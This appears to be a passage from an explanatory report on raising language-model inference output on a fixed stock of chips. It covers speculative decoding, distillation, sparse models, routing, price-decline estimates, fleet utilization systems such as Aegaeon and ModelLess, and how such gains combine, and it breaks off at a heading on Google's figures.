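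Newer models with many small experts do better. Ranjan and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested ten models, timing passes that checked three guesses for a single user. Such a pass took about twice as long as an ordinary one on Mixtral, but only 12% longer on Qwen3-235B, which has 128 experts per layer. One reason is that neighbouring tokens often use the same experts. In the smaller Qwen3-30B, four consecutive tokens needed an average of 19.5 different experts per layer, compared with 29 if the model had chosen them at random. Small experts also account for less of the running time than their share of the weights would suggest.

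With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the cache limited Qwen3-30B to 24 requests at once. At every batch size, checking drafted tokens took relatively less time than with short prompts. Checking passes and ordinary decoding passes both have to read the long caches, so the extra experts used in checking make less difference.

*Making Every Verified Token Count* (2026) distinguishes batches that use only some of the experts, batches that use all of them, and batches limited by arithmetic. Once a batch is large enough to use every expert, checking more guesses adds hardly any weights to read. In the earlier example of 64 chips serving 512 users, each expert receives 16 tokens per step on average. Checking five positions per user raises this to 80, still far below the 295 at which an H100's arithmetic becomes the limit for 8-bit weights. A full fleet running such a model may therefore gain more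 from speculation than the 10% to 20% estimated for a dense one, although the parts of the model that every token uses would reach their arithmetic limit sooner.

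## Smaller models: distillation, sparse designs and routing

Batching, better software, quantization and speculative decoding all keep roughly the same model. An operator can also switch to a different model that needs less computation per answer. This isn't strictly a same-chip gain, because users no longer get the same model. It counts as one only to the extent that the new model can do what the old one did.

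A new model can reduce the parameters the chip reads, the arithmetic per token, the KV cache per user or the number of tokens per task, but few designs reduce all four.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, the teacher. One method trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. Ordinary training text has only one next word at each point, such as "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 7% and all other words together 3%, so the student can also learn that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than "banana".

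The developer measures the gap between the two models at each position in the text:

gap = sum over all possible tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. If the student gives Canberra 50%, Sydney 40% and all other words, treated as one token, 10%, the gap is 0.37. The gap is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. Training adjusts the student's parameters to shrink the average gap over billions of positions.

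This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and it is simplest when both models use the same vocabulary. The alternative is to train the student on the teacher's written answers. The teacher solves a large set of problems, the developer discards the solutions that fail a check, and the student trains on the rest as ordinary text. This gives the student less information per token, but it works even if the developer can only buy the teacher's answers.

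### What a smaller model saves

A distilled student has fewer parameters to read and needs less arithmetic per token. It usually has fewer layers too, which makes its cache smaller. Suppose an operator replaces the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples with one that has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers instead of 80. Each token then takes 0.066 MB of cache instead of 0.16 MB. The larger model runs on groups of eight H100s and the smaller one on single chips, with 8-bit numbers, full memory and no communication delays:

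| Tokens held for each user | 70 billion parameters, tokens per second per chip | 8 billion parameters, tokens per second per chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5,900 | 21,200 | 3.6 |
| 8,000 | 2,200 | 5,800 | 2.7 |
| 32,000 | 570 | 1,440 | 2.5 |

The model is almost nine times smaller, but output rises much less because the chips spend most of their time reading caches. With long texts, the gain falls to the ratio between the two cache sizes. An operator that had been running the larger model on a single H100, at 1,250 tokens per second, would see a 17-fold gain from the same switch. Most of the difference in gains comes from that operator's severe shortage of memory.

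### Sparse designs

A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic without reducing the total number of parameters. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, but SemiAnalysis calculates that it uses only about 6% of them per token, or 42 GB at 8 bits. For a single user, the chips therefore read about one eighteenth as much data as they would for a dense model of the same size. They still have to store all 744 GB, which takes at least ten H100s before setting aside any memory for users' caches.

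The saving in reading weights from memory shrinks as batches grow, because different tokens use different experts. If a layer has 256 experts and the router sends each token to eight at random, one token uses 3% of the experts, 16 tokens use 40% on average and 64 tokens use 87%. The saving in arithmetic remains at any batch size, since each token still passes through only eight experts.

How much this helps a full fleet depends on which resource limits the chips. A sparse model with 140 billion parameters that uses 14 billion per token could answer a single user five times as fast as the dense 70-billion-parameter model with the same attention design, and prefill would need about a fifth of the main arithmetic. But on eight H100s with their memory full and 2,000 tokens per user, decode output would rise only from 5,900 to about 8,000 tokens per second per chip, because each user's cache is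 the same size and the extra parameters take up memory that could have held other users' caches.

The two models might also differ in quality. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by score and by the price of running the test. Sparse models offered the best value at moderate and high scores, while dense models were cheapest at the lowest scores and stopped improving at an error rate of about 40%. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that experts stop being useful below a certain size, and that routing tokens between chips adds too much overhead for small models. They also warn that the sparse models were often newer and may have had better training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

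### Cheaper attention for long texts

In ordinary attention, the chip reads the cache entries of every earlier token to produce a new token. Newer designs avoid this in two main ways. With sparse attention, a small index selects the earlier tokens that matter most, and the chip reads only those. It must still store the full cache, because a later token may need a different selection. With a sliding window, some layers use only the most recent tokens, so the server can delete those layers' older cache entries. The fixed-size state in most layers of Kimi K3 saves memory similarly.

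The two approaches relieve different limits. The next table returns to the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, with 32,000 tokens per user. In the sparse case, the chip reads 2,000 of those tokens and the index takes no time. In the window case, three quarters of the layers keep only the last 2,000 tokens:

| Attention | Users per chip | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip |
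|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 | 42 | 570 |
| Sparse | 14 | 254 | 3,450 |
| Sliding window | 46 | 41 | 1,870 |

Sparse attention gives the larger ideal gain, but each step then takes only four milliseconds, so adding four milliseconds of pauses between kernels, as in the earlier example, would halve the output. Running the index also takes time. For GLM-5.1, the TileRT engine reserves one of its eight chips for selecting tokens and uses the other seven for the attention itself.

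Both designs make almost no difference in short conversations. An operator can't just switch either one on, because the developer has to train the model to work with partial information about the text, so more efficient attention usually comes with a new model.

### Routing easy requests to small models

Many requests don't need the largest model. A router, often a small classifier, estimates each request's difficulty and picks a model for it. In a cascade, a small model answers every request first, and a large one answers only if a check rejects the first answer.

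Suppose the small model needs 1/3.6 of the large one's chip time, as in the case of 2,000 tokens per user. If 70% of requests go to the small model and all requests would take equally long on the large one, the fleet can handle twice as many. In a cascade, where the small model tries every request first and passes 30% on to the large one, the fleet can handle 1.7 times as many, because the failed attempts also take chip time. However, easy requests tend to be short. If the easy 70% account for only 30% of the chip time, routing them to the small model raises output by just 28%. The share of requests a company sends to a small model is therefore not enough to work out how much chip time it saves.

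Routing can also interfere with prefix caching, because one model can't use another's cache. If a coding agent changes models halfway through a job, the new model has to process the whole history. In the earlier coding example, that took 2.5 times as much chip time as writing the answer. It is usually better to route whole jobs than single steps.

### Matched comparisons

The clearest evidence would be a comparison of two models with the same score, listing the active parameters, tokens and chip time of each. Companies rarely publish all of these figures for their best models.

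Epoch AI comes closest with a comparison on FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2, set to reason briefly, reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold, a rate of about fivefold per year. Token use fell almost ninefold, so each token must have cost about three times as much.

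GPT-5.2 may not be a smaller model; OpenAI has not published the size of either one. The saving came from shorter answers. If the price per token was proportional to chip time, a fixed stock of accelerators could solve three times as many of these problems. If part of the higher price per token was profit, the gain was larger, up to almost ninefold if each token took no more chip time than before.

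Epoch AI also found that open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several tests. Even the best of these cards have only about 32 GB of memory, less than half of an H100's. However, the lag can't be converted into a gain in how much inference each chip can serve.

#### Microsoft's own products

Microsoft (2026) reported on its July 29 earnings call that GPU costs fell by 89% in Dynamics 365, its business software, and by up to 84% in PowerPoint when it used its own MAI models. Dynamics 365 used a voice model, MAI-Voice-2-Flash, and PowerPoint used an image model, MAI-Image-2.5. If an hour on a chip cost the same before and after, the same chips could handle about nine times as much voice work in Dynamics 365 and up to about six times as many images in PowerPoint.

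These are among the largest savings any operator has reported, but they are hard to interpret. Chief executive Satya Nadella did not name the models that the new ones replaced or cite a test showing that the new ones were as good. If a large general model had been handling a narrow task, almost any specialised model would have saved a lot. Some of the saving might also come from hardware. Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip now runs MAI models, and the company says the chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its fleet, but that alone would explain only a small part of a ninefold saving.

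The claims about text models bear more directly on the main question but are vaguer. Nadella said that MAI-Code-1-Flash offers "comparable quality to GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks" in Excel, at significantly lower cost. In GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, developers accepted more of its code, and median token use was 10% lower. Both products still offer larger models for other work, so this is routing rather than full replacement. Microsoft also claimed that its security model outperforms Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost, but only when combined with Microsoft's own multi-agent software, which a fair test would also give to Mythos.

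Google made a similar claim without giving a figure. According to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026), the cost per response in AI Mode, a Google search feature, is at its lowest since launch even though Google now uses more powerful models.

### What falling prices can show

Since companies publish prices but not chip time, most estimates of progress rely on prices. Some of the falls are enormous. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) contrasts GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens in 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a better model that cost $0.10 in 2025. But the price of a task has four components:

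price per task = tokens × chip time per token × cost of chip time × markup

Only the first two affect what a fixed stock of chips can do, and price data may not separate them from the rest. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at $60 and then, in September 2022, at $20, with the same benchmark score. OpenAI may have served the model more efficiently or accepted a lower profit.

#### Splitting the price decline into parts

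Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They collected the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. To remove most of the effect of profits, they repeated the estimate for open models, which any company can host, so competition keeps markups low. Finally, they adjusted for hardware costs, which they assumed fell by 30% a year.

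AIME is a mathematics competition for school students. The competition row below comes from dividing the decline for all models by the decline for open ones:

| Annual factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall among open models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Part due to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder | 3.2 | 3.3 |

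So an operator whose chips don't change might get only about threefold of a five- to tenfold annual fall in price. On AIME, market competition accounts for most of the difference. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the estimate was 4.7, but it rests on only 13 data points, which are also consistent with no fall.

Multiplying the remainder by the gains from earlier sections would count some improvements twice. The remainder includes everything apart from hardware that made open models cheaper to serve, and hosts were adopting better engines and lower precision during those months. It also depends heavily on which models are included. With all open models, rather than just the best-value ones, the hardware-adjusted figure is 1.9 for AIME and 0.85 for GPQA-Diamond, where a figure below 1 means the adjusted price rose. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many developers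 were optimising for other things, such as speed. The higher figure for the best-value models is more relevant to an operator, who can choose those models, but it describes a selected group.

#### Why the estimates differ so much

| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to March 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed score | 13-fold |
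| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability, across the market | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |

In an early estimate, Epoch AI found that the price per token for GPT-4's level of performance on difficult science questions fell 40-fold per year. The estimate doesn't account for the number of tokens used, so a reasoning model with a low price per token looks cheap even if it writes ten times as many. It also covers the first years of the market, and Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines may not last.

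Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, published in September 2026, does account for tokens, because it follows the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each level of performance. But it is based on prices, so it also reflects new hardware and lower profits. If the hardware adjustment from Gundlach and colleagues also applies here, about ninefold remains before accounting for any change in profits.

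*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, across the whole market rather than just among the cheapest models. The estimate combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. Other ways of handling measurement error and suspect benchmarks give annual declines between 29% and 59%. Individual models hardly got cheaper. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were better than the old ones at a similar price. Half of the decline happened in two months of 2025, and the paper's price index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

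The first version of Zhu's paper also reported that the price per completed task was falling, but the revised version withdraws that result. The paper's token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. Every estimate is compatible with either a rise or a fall in that price. The data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't refute the 13-fold estimate either.

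Threefold a year is therefore a plausible estimate of the combined gain from better models and better serving on the same chips in 2024 and 2025, for an operator that always chose the best-value model. The index was flat in early 2026, so the same rate may not continue. However, list prices could stay level while the chip time needed keeps falling, especially when demand exceeds supply.

### Training efficiency is a separate quantity

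Estimates of "algorithmic progress" often refer to how much less computation a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Such a gain doesn't reduce the computation needed for each answer unless the developer also makes the model smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which the number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation. By this rule, a tenfold gain in training efficiency would allow a model with about a third of the parameters, and so about a third of the arithmetic per token. A developer can also depart from the rule by training a small model on far more text than usual, which takes more computation in training but saves some on every later answer.

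### When "the same quality" is not the same

Equal scores on one test show only that two models are equally good at that test. Zhu checked his single capability scale against answers to individual questions. On five benchmarks, the median correlation between the rankings was 0.73, but on chess puzzles it was only 0.10. Two models with the same overall capability can perform very differently on a particular task.

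Newer models may also have been trained on the test questions. Zhu could check nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and six showed patterns consistent with this. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but narrowed the newer models' lead, and in one version of the calculation it reduced the annual price decline from 59% to 32%. Test scores could similarly overstate the ability of small models distilled on problems resembling a popular test.

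Some losses come from size itself, because a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. It may solve a mathematics problem that contains all the necessary information, yet fail on a question about local tax law. Looking facts up can help, but the search results add input tokens. Quantized models lost the most on long inputs and in languages other than English, and operators should test small models on both.

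Longer answers can cancel much of the gain. In the first section's example, the small model completes 60% of tasks and the large one 90%. At those rates, a 3.6-fold rise in tokens per chip yields 2.4 times as many finished tasks. If the small model writes twice as many tokens per attempt, finished tasks per chip rise by only 20%. Longer answers also need more cache, which could eliminate the remaining gain.

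Users may also want better quality instead of staying at a fixed level. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching an older model fell. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the progress disappears when the price of running the test is held constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks, and that frontier models still cost about 3% as much as human labour on tasks they complete half the time. Even if that is right, the longer tasks use chip time that efficiency gains had freed.

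Not all customers switch to the newest and largest models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported strong demand for the company's cheaper Flash models, but said the next frontier models will need "much larger base models". A fleet that serves mostly routine requests can keep more of the efficiency gain from smaller models than one whose customers always want the newest model.

### The chips needed to make a small model

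Someone has to train the student and the teacher before an operator can save anything. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. For H100s that reach 40% of their 16-bit peak, the two models from the example above would need roughly:

| Step | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| The teacher writes 100 billion tokens of answers | 200 |
| The student trains on those answers | 140 |
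| The student's earlier training on 15 trillion tokens of text | 21,000 |
| The teacher's training on the same amount of text | 184,000 |

An operator with 1,000 H100s that switched all its short conversations to the student would free about 720 chips. If a suitable small model already existed, then within half a day the freed chips would provide as much compute as the distillation had used. If the operator had to train the student from scratch, recovering the compute would take a month. It would take eight years for an operator with ten chips, so small operators depend on models that others release.

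Training the teacher takes by far the most compute in distillation, and a good student model depends on having a good teacher. If a chip limit slowed the training of new large models, improved small ones would probably arrive more slowly too.

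## Utilization: idle, reserved and badly shared chips

The gains described so far raise a chip's output while it has requests to process. Many chips have no requests for much of the day, so an operator can also raise output by giving them more work.

### How chips go to waste

| State of the chip | Typical cause | What would raise output |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | No job fits the free chips | Better placement of jobs |
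| Assigned but idle | A loaded model receives no requests | Sharing the chip with other work |
| Busy on few requests | A model has only one or two users at a time | Larger batches |
| Busy but far below peak arithmetic | The chip is waiting for its memory | Larger batches, fewer bits, speculative decoding |

Unassigned chips are often hard to use. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters, which had plenty of idle chips in total, but they were scattered across machines, lacked matching ordinary processors, were too far apart on the network or were reserved. A model that needs eight linked chips can't run on eight machines with one free chip each.

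Software faults can leave an assigned chip idle. *Herschel* (2026) describes a GLM-5.2 prefill service whose four accelerators were idle for 13.8 seconds of a 25-second window because the programs controlling them were waiting for commands.

Jobs can wait in long queues while chips go unused. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) monitored 319 A100s at a university for ten days in late 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job that needed one chip and two days for a job that needed several, yet only 29% of the chips' processing blocks were active on average. Jobs that never used their chips took up only 2.8% of the reserved time, so jobs that used a small part of a chip were a bigger problem. Chemists and chemical engineers reserved most of the chip time, so the 29% doesn't describe a language model service.

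### Why a monitor can show 100%

NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, reports "GPU utilization", which *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) describes as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel is running. An A100 has 108 processing blocks, and Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a job using only one of them can show 100% utilization.

A language model decoding for a single user can produce the same reading, because its kernels run one after another with almost no gaps. In the worked example of the 70-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic units would still be idle more than 99% of the time.

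More detailed counters can mislead too. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, ran Qwen3-14B on an H100 with 32 users. A counter often called "SM utilization" read about 72% during the main calculations. But the chip's matrix units process 64 rows at a time, and only 32 of them held real tokens. With one to eight users, real tokens filled 1.6% to 12.5% of the rows. Tuning the kernels can't recover this loss, because only more tokens per step would fill the rows.

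### Why operators keep idle chips

Operators need enough chips for the busiest hour and spares for failures, so Google counts idle machines in the energy use of its Gemini prompts.

DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models, ending at noon on February 28, 2025. The service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If DeepSeek had reserved all 278 servers around the clock, 18% of their time would have gone unused. Instead, it moved servers to research and training at night, according to its own account, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. During the day it ran these models on all its servers, so peak demand may have exceeded their capacity.

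The disclosure shows how many chips the service held but not how busy they were. DeepSeek also reported 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens for the day, and said each server averaged 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. At those rates, the day's tokens would occupy about 96 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, or 227 in total. That matches the average number in use, so the rates must already include any idle moments and can't be used to work out how much more a fully loaded server would produce.

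Rarely used models waste chips at any hour. Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio sells access to hundreds of models. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 94.1% of 779 models received only 1.35% of the requests but held 17.7% of about 30,000 chips. In slides for the paper, they calculate that each of these chips received 0.118 requests per second during the hour they studied, compared with an estimate of over 2 for a well-loaded chip.

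Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, has the same problem. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, examined about 1,000 of its little-used services, which held about 4,000 H20 chips. About 3,000 of those chips were assigned to services with no real traffic. Ant Group kept these services running in case it needed to return to an older version or run more tests.

### How Aegaeon shares a chip between models

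The simplest way to share a chip is to load several models into its memory at once, and there is often room. *Harvest* (2026) cites a cloud provider whose inference chips used 43% of their memory on average, although in a cluster for developing language models, half the chips used more than 75%. But the models in Model Studio average 25.1 GB, so an 80 GB chip holds only two or three.

The alternative is to load a model when a request for it arrives. Earlier systems of this kind let each model finish its current answers before the chip switched to another, so every model with an unfinished answer needed its own chip. If requests arrive at random, the average number of such models is:

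active models = models × (1 − e^(−requests per second for each model × seconds per request))

At Alibaba, the average model received 0.037 requests per second, and each request took 16.79 seconds. At that rate, 100 models together receive fewer than four requests per second, but about 46 of them are active at any moment, so each chip can serve only about two models.

Aegaeon, a system from Alibaba and Peking University, gets around this limit by switching models in the middle of an answer. This works because chips can generate tokens faster than users need them. In an example from the paper, a chip serves three models and must give each user a token every 0.1 seconds, but it can produce one every 0.025 seconds. It runs the first model for three seconds, generating 120 tokens for each of that model's users, enough to last 12 seconds at the required rate. In the remaining nine seconds, it runs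 the other two models for three seconds each and spends three seconds switching. It then returns to the first model just as its users' tokens run out.

The method needs very fast switching. An ordinary engine took up to 26.9 seconds to start a model with 13 billion parameters, and much of that time was spent on steps other than loading the weights. Aegaeon starts the engine once and keeps it running. It stores the weights of many models in the server's main memory and manages the chip's memory itself, so it can clear a model instantly. If there is room, it copies the next model to the chip while the current one is running, and it moves KV caches in and out at the same time. These changes cut the switching time by up to 97%. In tests, about half of the switches were almost immediate and the rest took less than a second.

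Aegaeon also runs prefill and decode on different chips. For prefill, it groups up to eight waiting requests for the same model, so the chips don't have to switch models for every request.

Aegaeon served 70 models on 16 H800s, an average of 4.4 models per chip. Each model received 0.1 requests per second, and Aegaeon delivered at least 90% of tokens on time. Alibaba Cloud (2025) reports up to seven models per chip, but that figure counts only the ten chips used for decoding and excludes the six used for prefill.

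The latency targets were loose, at ten seconds for the first token and ten tokens per second after that. When Xiang and colleagues made the targets five times stricter, Aegaeon no longer outperformed a system that permanently keeps up to two models in each chip's memory.

### From 1,192 chips to 213

Alibaba then used Aegaeon to serve 47 models in Model Studio. Of these, 28 had 1.8 to 7 billion parameters and ran on one chip each, while 19 had 32 to 72 billion and ran on four chips each. Aegaeon cut the number of H20s needed for the 47 models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. Average utilization over 70 hours was 48.1%. Previously, it ranged from 13.3% for the least loaded model to 33.9% for the most loaded one. Xiang and colleagues saw no missed latency targets during the 70 hours.

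Putting several models on each chip probably explains only part of the saving. One copy of each model would occupy 104 chips. If the old setup used the same number of chips per copy, it had about eleven copies of each model on average, presumably to handle bursts and failures. With Aegaeon, Alibaba still uses about twice as many chips as one copy of each model would occupy. Much of the saving may therefore come from letting all the models share one set of spare chips.

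This would also explain why utilization rose only 1.4- to 3.6-fold while the number of chips fell 5.6-fold. With fewer copies of a model, more of its requests end up in the same batch, so they take less chip time in total.

In *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*, Tom's Hardware doubts that other companies would save as much, because the result may depend on Alibaba's tightly integrated network and software.

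#### The gain for the whole fleet

The 5.6-fold improvement applies only to the 47 models. Suppose Alibaba could save 82% of the chips used for all its rarely used models. These models take up 17.7% of the fleet, so this would free 14.5% of all chips (0.177 × 0.82). The other 85.5% could do all the existing work, so the whole fleet could do 1.17 times as much (1 ÷ 0.855).

Combining the two percentages is an extrapolation, because the 1,192 chips are only 4% of the 30,000. The percentages do describe similar models, since the paper counts a model as rarely used if it receives fewer than 1.16 requests per second, and the busiest of the 47 received 1.13. Alibaba has actually freed 979 chips, about 3.3% of the fleet, which is a 1.03-fold gain.

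The remaining models may also offer smaller savings, because they probably have fewer spare copies to remove. The 47 models held about 25 chips each, while rarely used models as a whole averaged about seven. Even if the rarely used models needed no chips, the fleet would gain only 1.22-fold. A company that serves a few popular models of its own has even less to gain from this kind of sharing.

### Lending idle chips

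Ant Group's ModelLess uses a service's chips for other work when the service is idle. If no request arrives for a set time, the system moves the model's weights to the server's ordinary memory and puts another model on the chips. It loads the original model back onto the chips when the next request for that model arrives.

Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to the services that had traffic, which held 1,100 chips. With a waiting time of 60 seconds, the services could have lent out 38% of their chip time, equivalent to 417 chips. Choosing the best waiting time for each service in hindsight raised this to 46%. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume there is always work to fill the gaps and free chips are always in usable groups.

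The result depends heavily on how fast a model can return. GLM-5.2 took about four seconds to wake on eight chips, but over four minutes to restart fully. If every return took 240 seconds, the services could lend less than 8% of their time without breaking their latency targets.

If Ant Group could also lend out the 3,000 chips without traffic, about 85% of the 4,000 would be available for other work. This is close to Alibaba's 82%, but Shi and colleagues did not test this scenario.

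Work on borrowed chips has to be able to stop and continue later, because it is interrupted often. In the replay, a service took its chips back about 99 times a day. Half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, although 59% of the idle time fell in periods of over an hour. In a four-hour test on one server, pausing the borrowing work's requests produced 22% more tokens than cancelling and restarting them, but the test ran each method only once.

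Lending also delays some of the service's own users. In the same test, their median wait for the first token was under 0.2 seconds, but the wait was ten seconds or more for about one request in a hundred.

### Bulk jobs and time zones

Borrowed chips are best suited to bulk jobs that can wait for hours, such as summarising a large archive. In ModelLess, customers queue such requests and collect the answers later, with no promised completion time.

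Delaying some jobs can also lower the daily peak. Suppose a service needs 100 chips at its busiest and 60 on average. If a quarter of its requests can wait, the urgent ones need only 75 chips at the peak. The delayed requests fit into the quieter hours, so 75 chips can do all the work, and the original 100 could do 1.33 times as much. If 40% of requests can wait, 60 chips are enough, and the original 100 could do 1.67 times as much.

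Operators can offer a discount to persuade customers to wait. DeepSeek, for example, automatically lowered its prices at night. Such a discount frees chips during the daytime peak only if it moves daytime requests to the night. If it mostly attracts new requests, the chips do more work at night but the daytime shortage remains.

Operators with customers on several continents can also send daytime requests from Asia to chips in America, where it is night. Suppose two regions each need 100 chips for twelve hours and 40 for the other twelve, at opposite times. By sharing chips, they need 140 instead of 200, so each chip serves 1.43 times as much. Sending a request around the world adds only a fraction of a second, but the conversation's KV cache has to be on the same continent as the chips, and privacy laws may require some data to stay where it is. An operator that already fills its chips with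 bulk jobs at night would gain much less.

### The limit on filling idle time

A fleet that is busy 60% of the time can gain at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67-fold, from filling the rest. A service with waiting users has to stop before that, because random arrivals create queues. Standard queueing formulas give these average waits, measured in multiples of the time it takes to process one request:

| Share of time busy | Wait with one machine | Wait with ten machines sharing a queue | Gain over 60% |
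|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.03 | |
| 80% | 4 | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.7 | 1.58 |

The formulas assume that each machine handles one request at a time. A real server adds new requests to its batch, so as load rises, output slows first and requests queue only when the memory is full. The table still shows why sharing helps, since ten pooled machines that are busy 90% of the time have shorter waits than a single machine that is busy 60% of the time. It also shows why the last few percent of capacity are best left to bulk jobs, which can wait when urgent requests arrive.

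The limit of 1.67 applies only to idle time. If the chips are busy with small batches, the operator can gain more by filling the batches, which raises throughput per busy chip. Pooling rarely used models doesn't fill batches by itself, because requests for different models can't share a batch.

### Moving chips from training to serving

AI developers can also serve more inference by reassigning chips from training and research. This doesn't make any chip more efficient, and a developer can do it only once.

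Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives a rare look at how a large developer divides its computing. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of that spending, down from at most 44% a year earlier. It estimates that free users accounted for no more than $640 million, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

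If chip time is proportional to spending, moving all of that 66% to customers would roughly triple the inference they receive, and moving half would double it. These figures are rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, and some may suit training better than serving. Part of the 66% also already goes to inference for employees who use Claude in their work.

Anthropic could probably reassign many of these chips quickly, since it manages all its computing as one shared resource. It says customers want more than it can supply, yet it uses most of its compute for other things. It apparently values its research more than the additional sales, so it might keep much of this reserve even if it couldn't buy more chips.

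DeepSeek uses some of its chips for inference and also for research and training every day. Keeping all 278 servers on inference overnight would give the service 23% more chip time, but all of that time would come from research and training.

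## How the gains combine, and what operators report for whole fleets

Paged memory can raise output two- to fourfold, 8-bit numbers can raise it up to twofold, and filling idle chips can raise it by half or more. Multiplying such figures usually gives a total that is far too high. Reports from Google and Microsoft on their own fleets provide a check on that total, although most of their figures also include gains from new chips or new models.

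### Gains on part of the work

Suppose decode takes 60% of a fleet's chip time and prefill takes the other 40%. Engineers then double the speed of decode. The same requests now need 30% of the original chip time for decode and still 40% for prefill, or 70% in total. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Engineers call the general formula Amdahl's law:

overall gain = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time affected + share of time affected ÷ gain on that share)

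Doubling decode speed a second time raises output by only 27%, because decode takes up just 43% of the time after the first doubling. Even if decode took no time, output would be only 2.5 times the original.

The operator may also have to move chips to get the gain. If 40 chips run only prefill and 60 run only decode, doubling decode speed leaves half the decode chips idle, because the prefill chips can't supply requests any faster. Output rises 1.43-fold only after the operator moves about 17 chips from decode to prefill.

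### Gains on the same bottleneck

Two techniques that reduce the same delay can't both remove it. Consider again the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, with full memory, 2,000 tokens per user, free drafting and an 80% acceptance rate:

| Change | Tokens per second per chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,900 | |
| Speculative decoding with four guesses | 7,400 | 1.3 |
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit cache | 8,400 | 1.4 |
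| Both | 8,400 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the two gains predicts an increase of almost 1.8-fold, but speculation with four drafted tokens adds nothing once the cache is smaller. Both techniques give the arithmetic units more to do for each byte the chip reads. With 4-bit caches, each chip has room for 435 users instead of 217, so arithmetic already takes more than half of each pass. Checking four drafted tokens for every user then takes about as much time as it saves. Drafting only one token would help, but the total gain would still be only 1.6-fold.

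### Gains counted from different starting points

An operator can easily count the same gain twice. The 2.58-fold gain that Han and Qu measured with 64 concurrent requests already includes a factor of 1.90 from the switch to vLLM. An operator that attributed the whole 2.58 to quantization and multiplied it by 1.90 for vLLM would expect a 4.9-fold gain.

### Gains that do multiply

Gains multiply when they affect different terms of the capacity identity. An operator that raises the share of time its chips are busy from 50% to 75%, and the throughput of a busy chip by 20%, gets 1.8 times the output, as long as enough requests arrive.

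Some gains reinforce each other. Elsworth and colleagues point out that a smaller model leaves room for larger batches within the same latency target. An operator with a strict target can therefore gain more from a smaller model than the reduction in computation per token suggests.

### Google's figures

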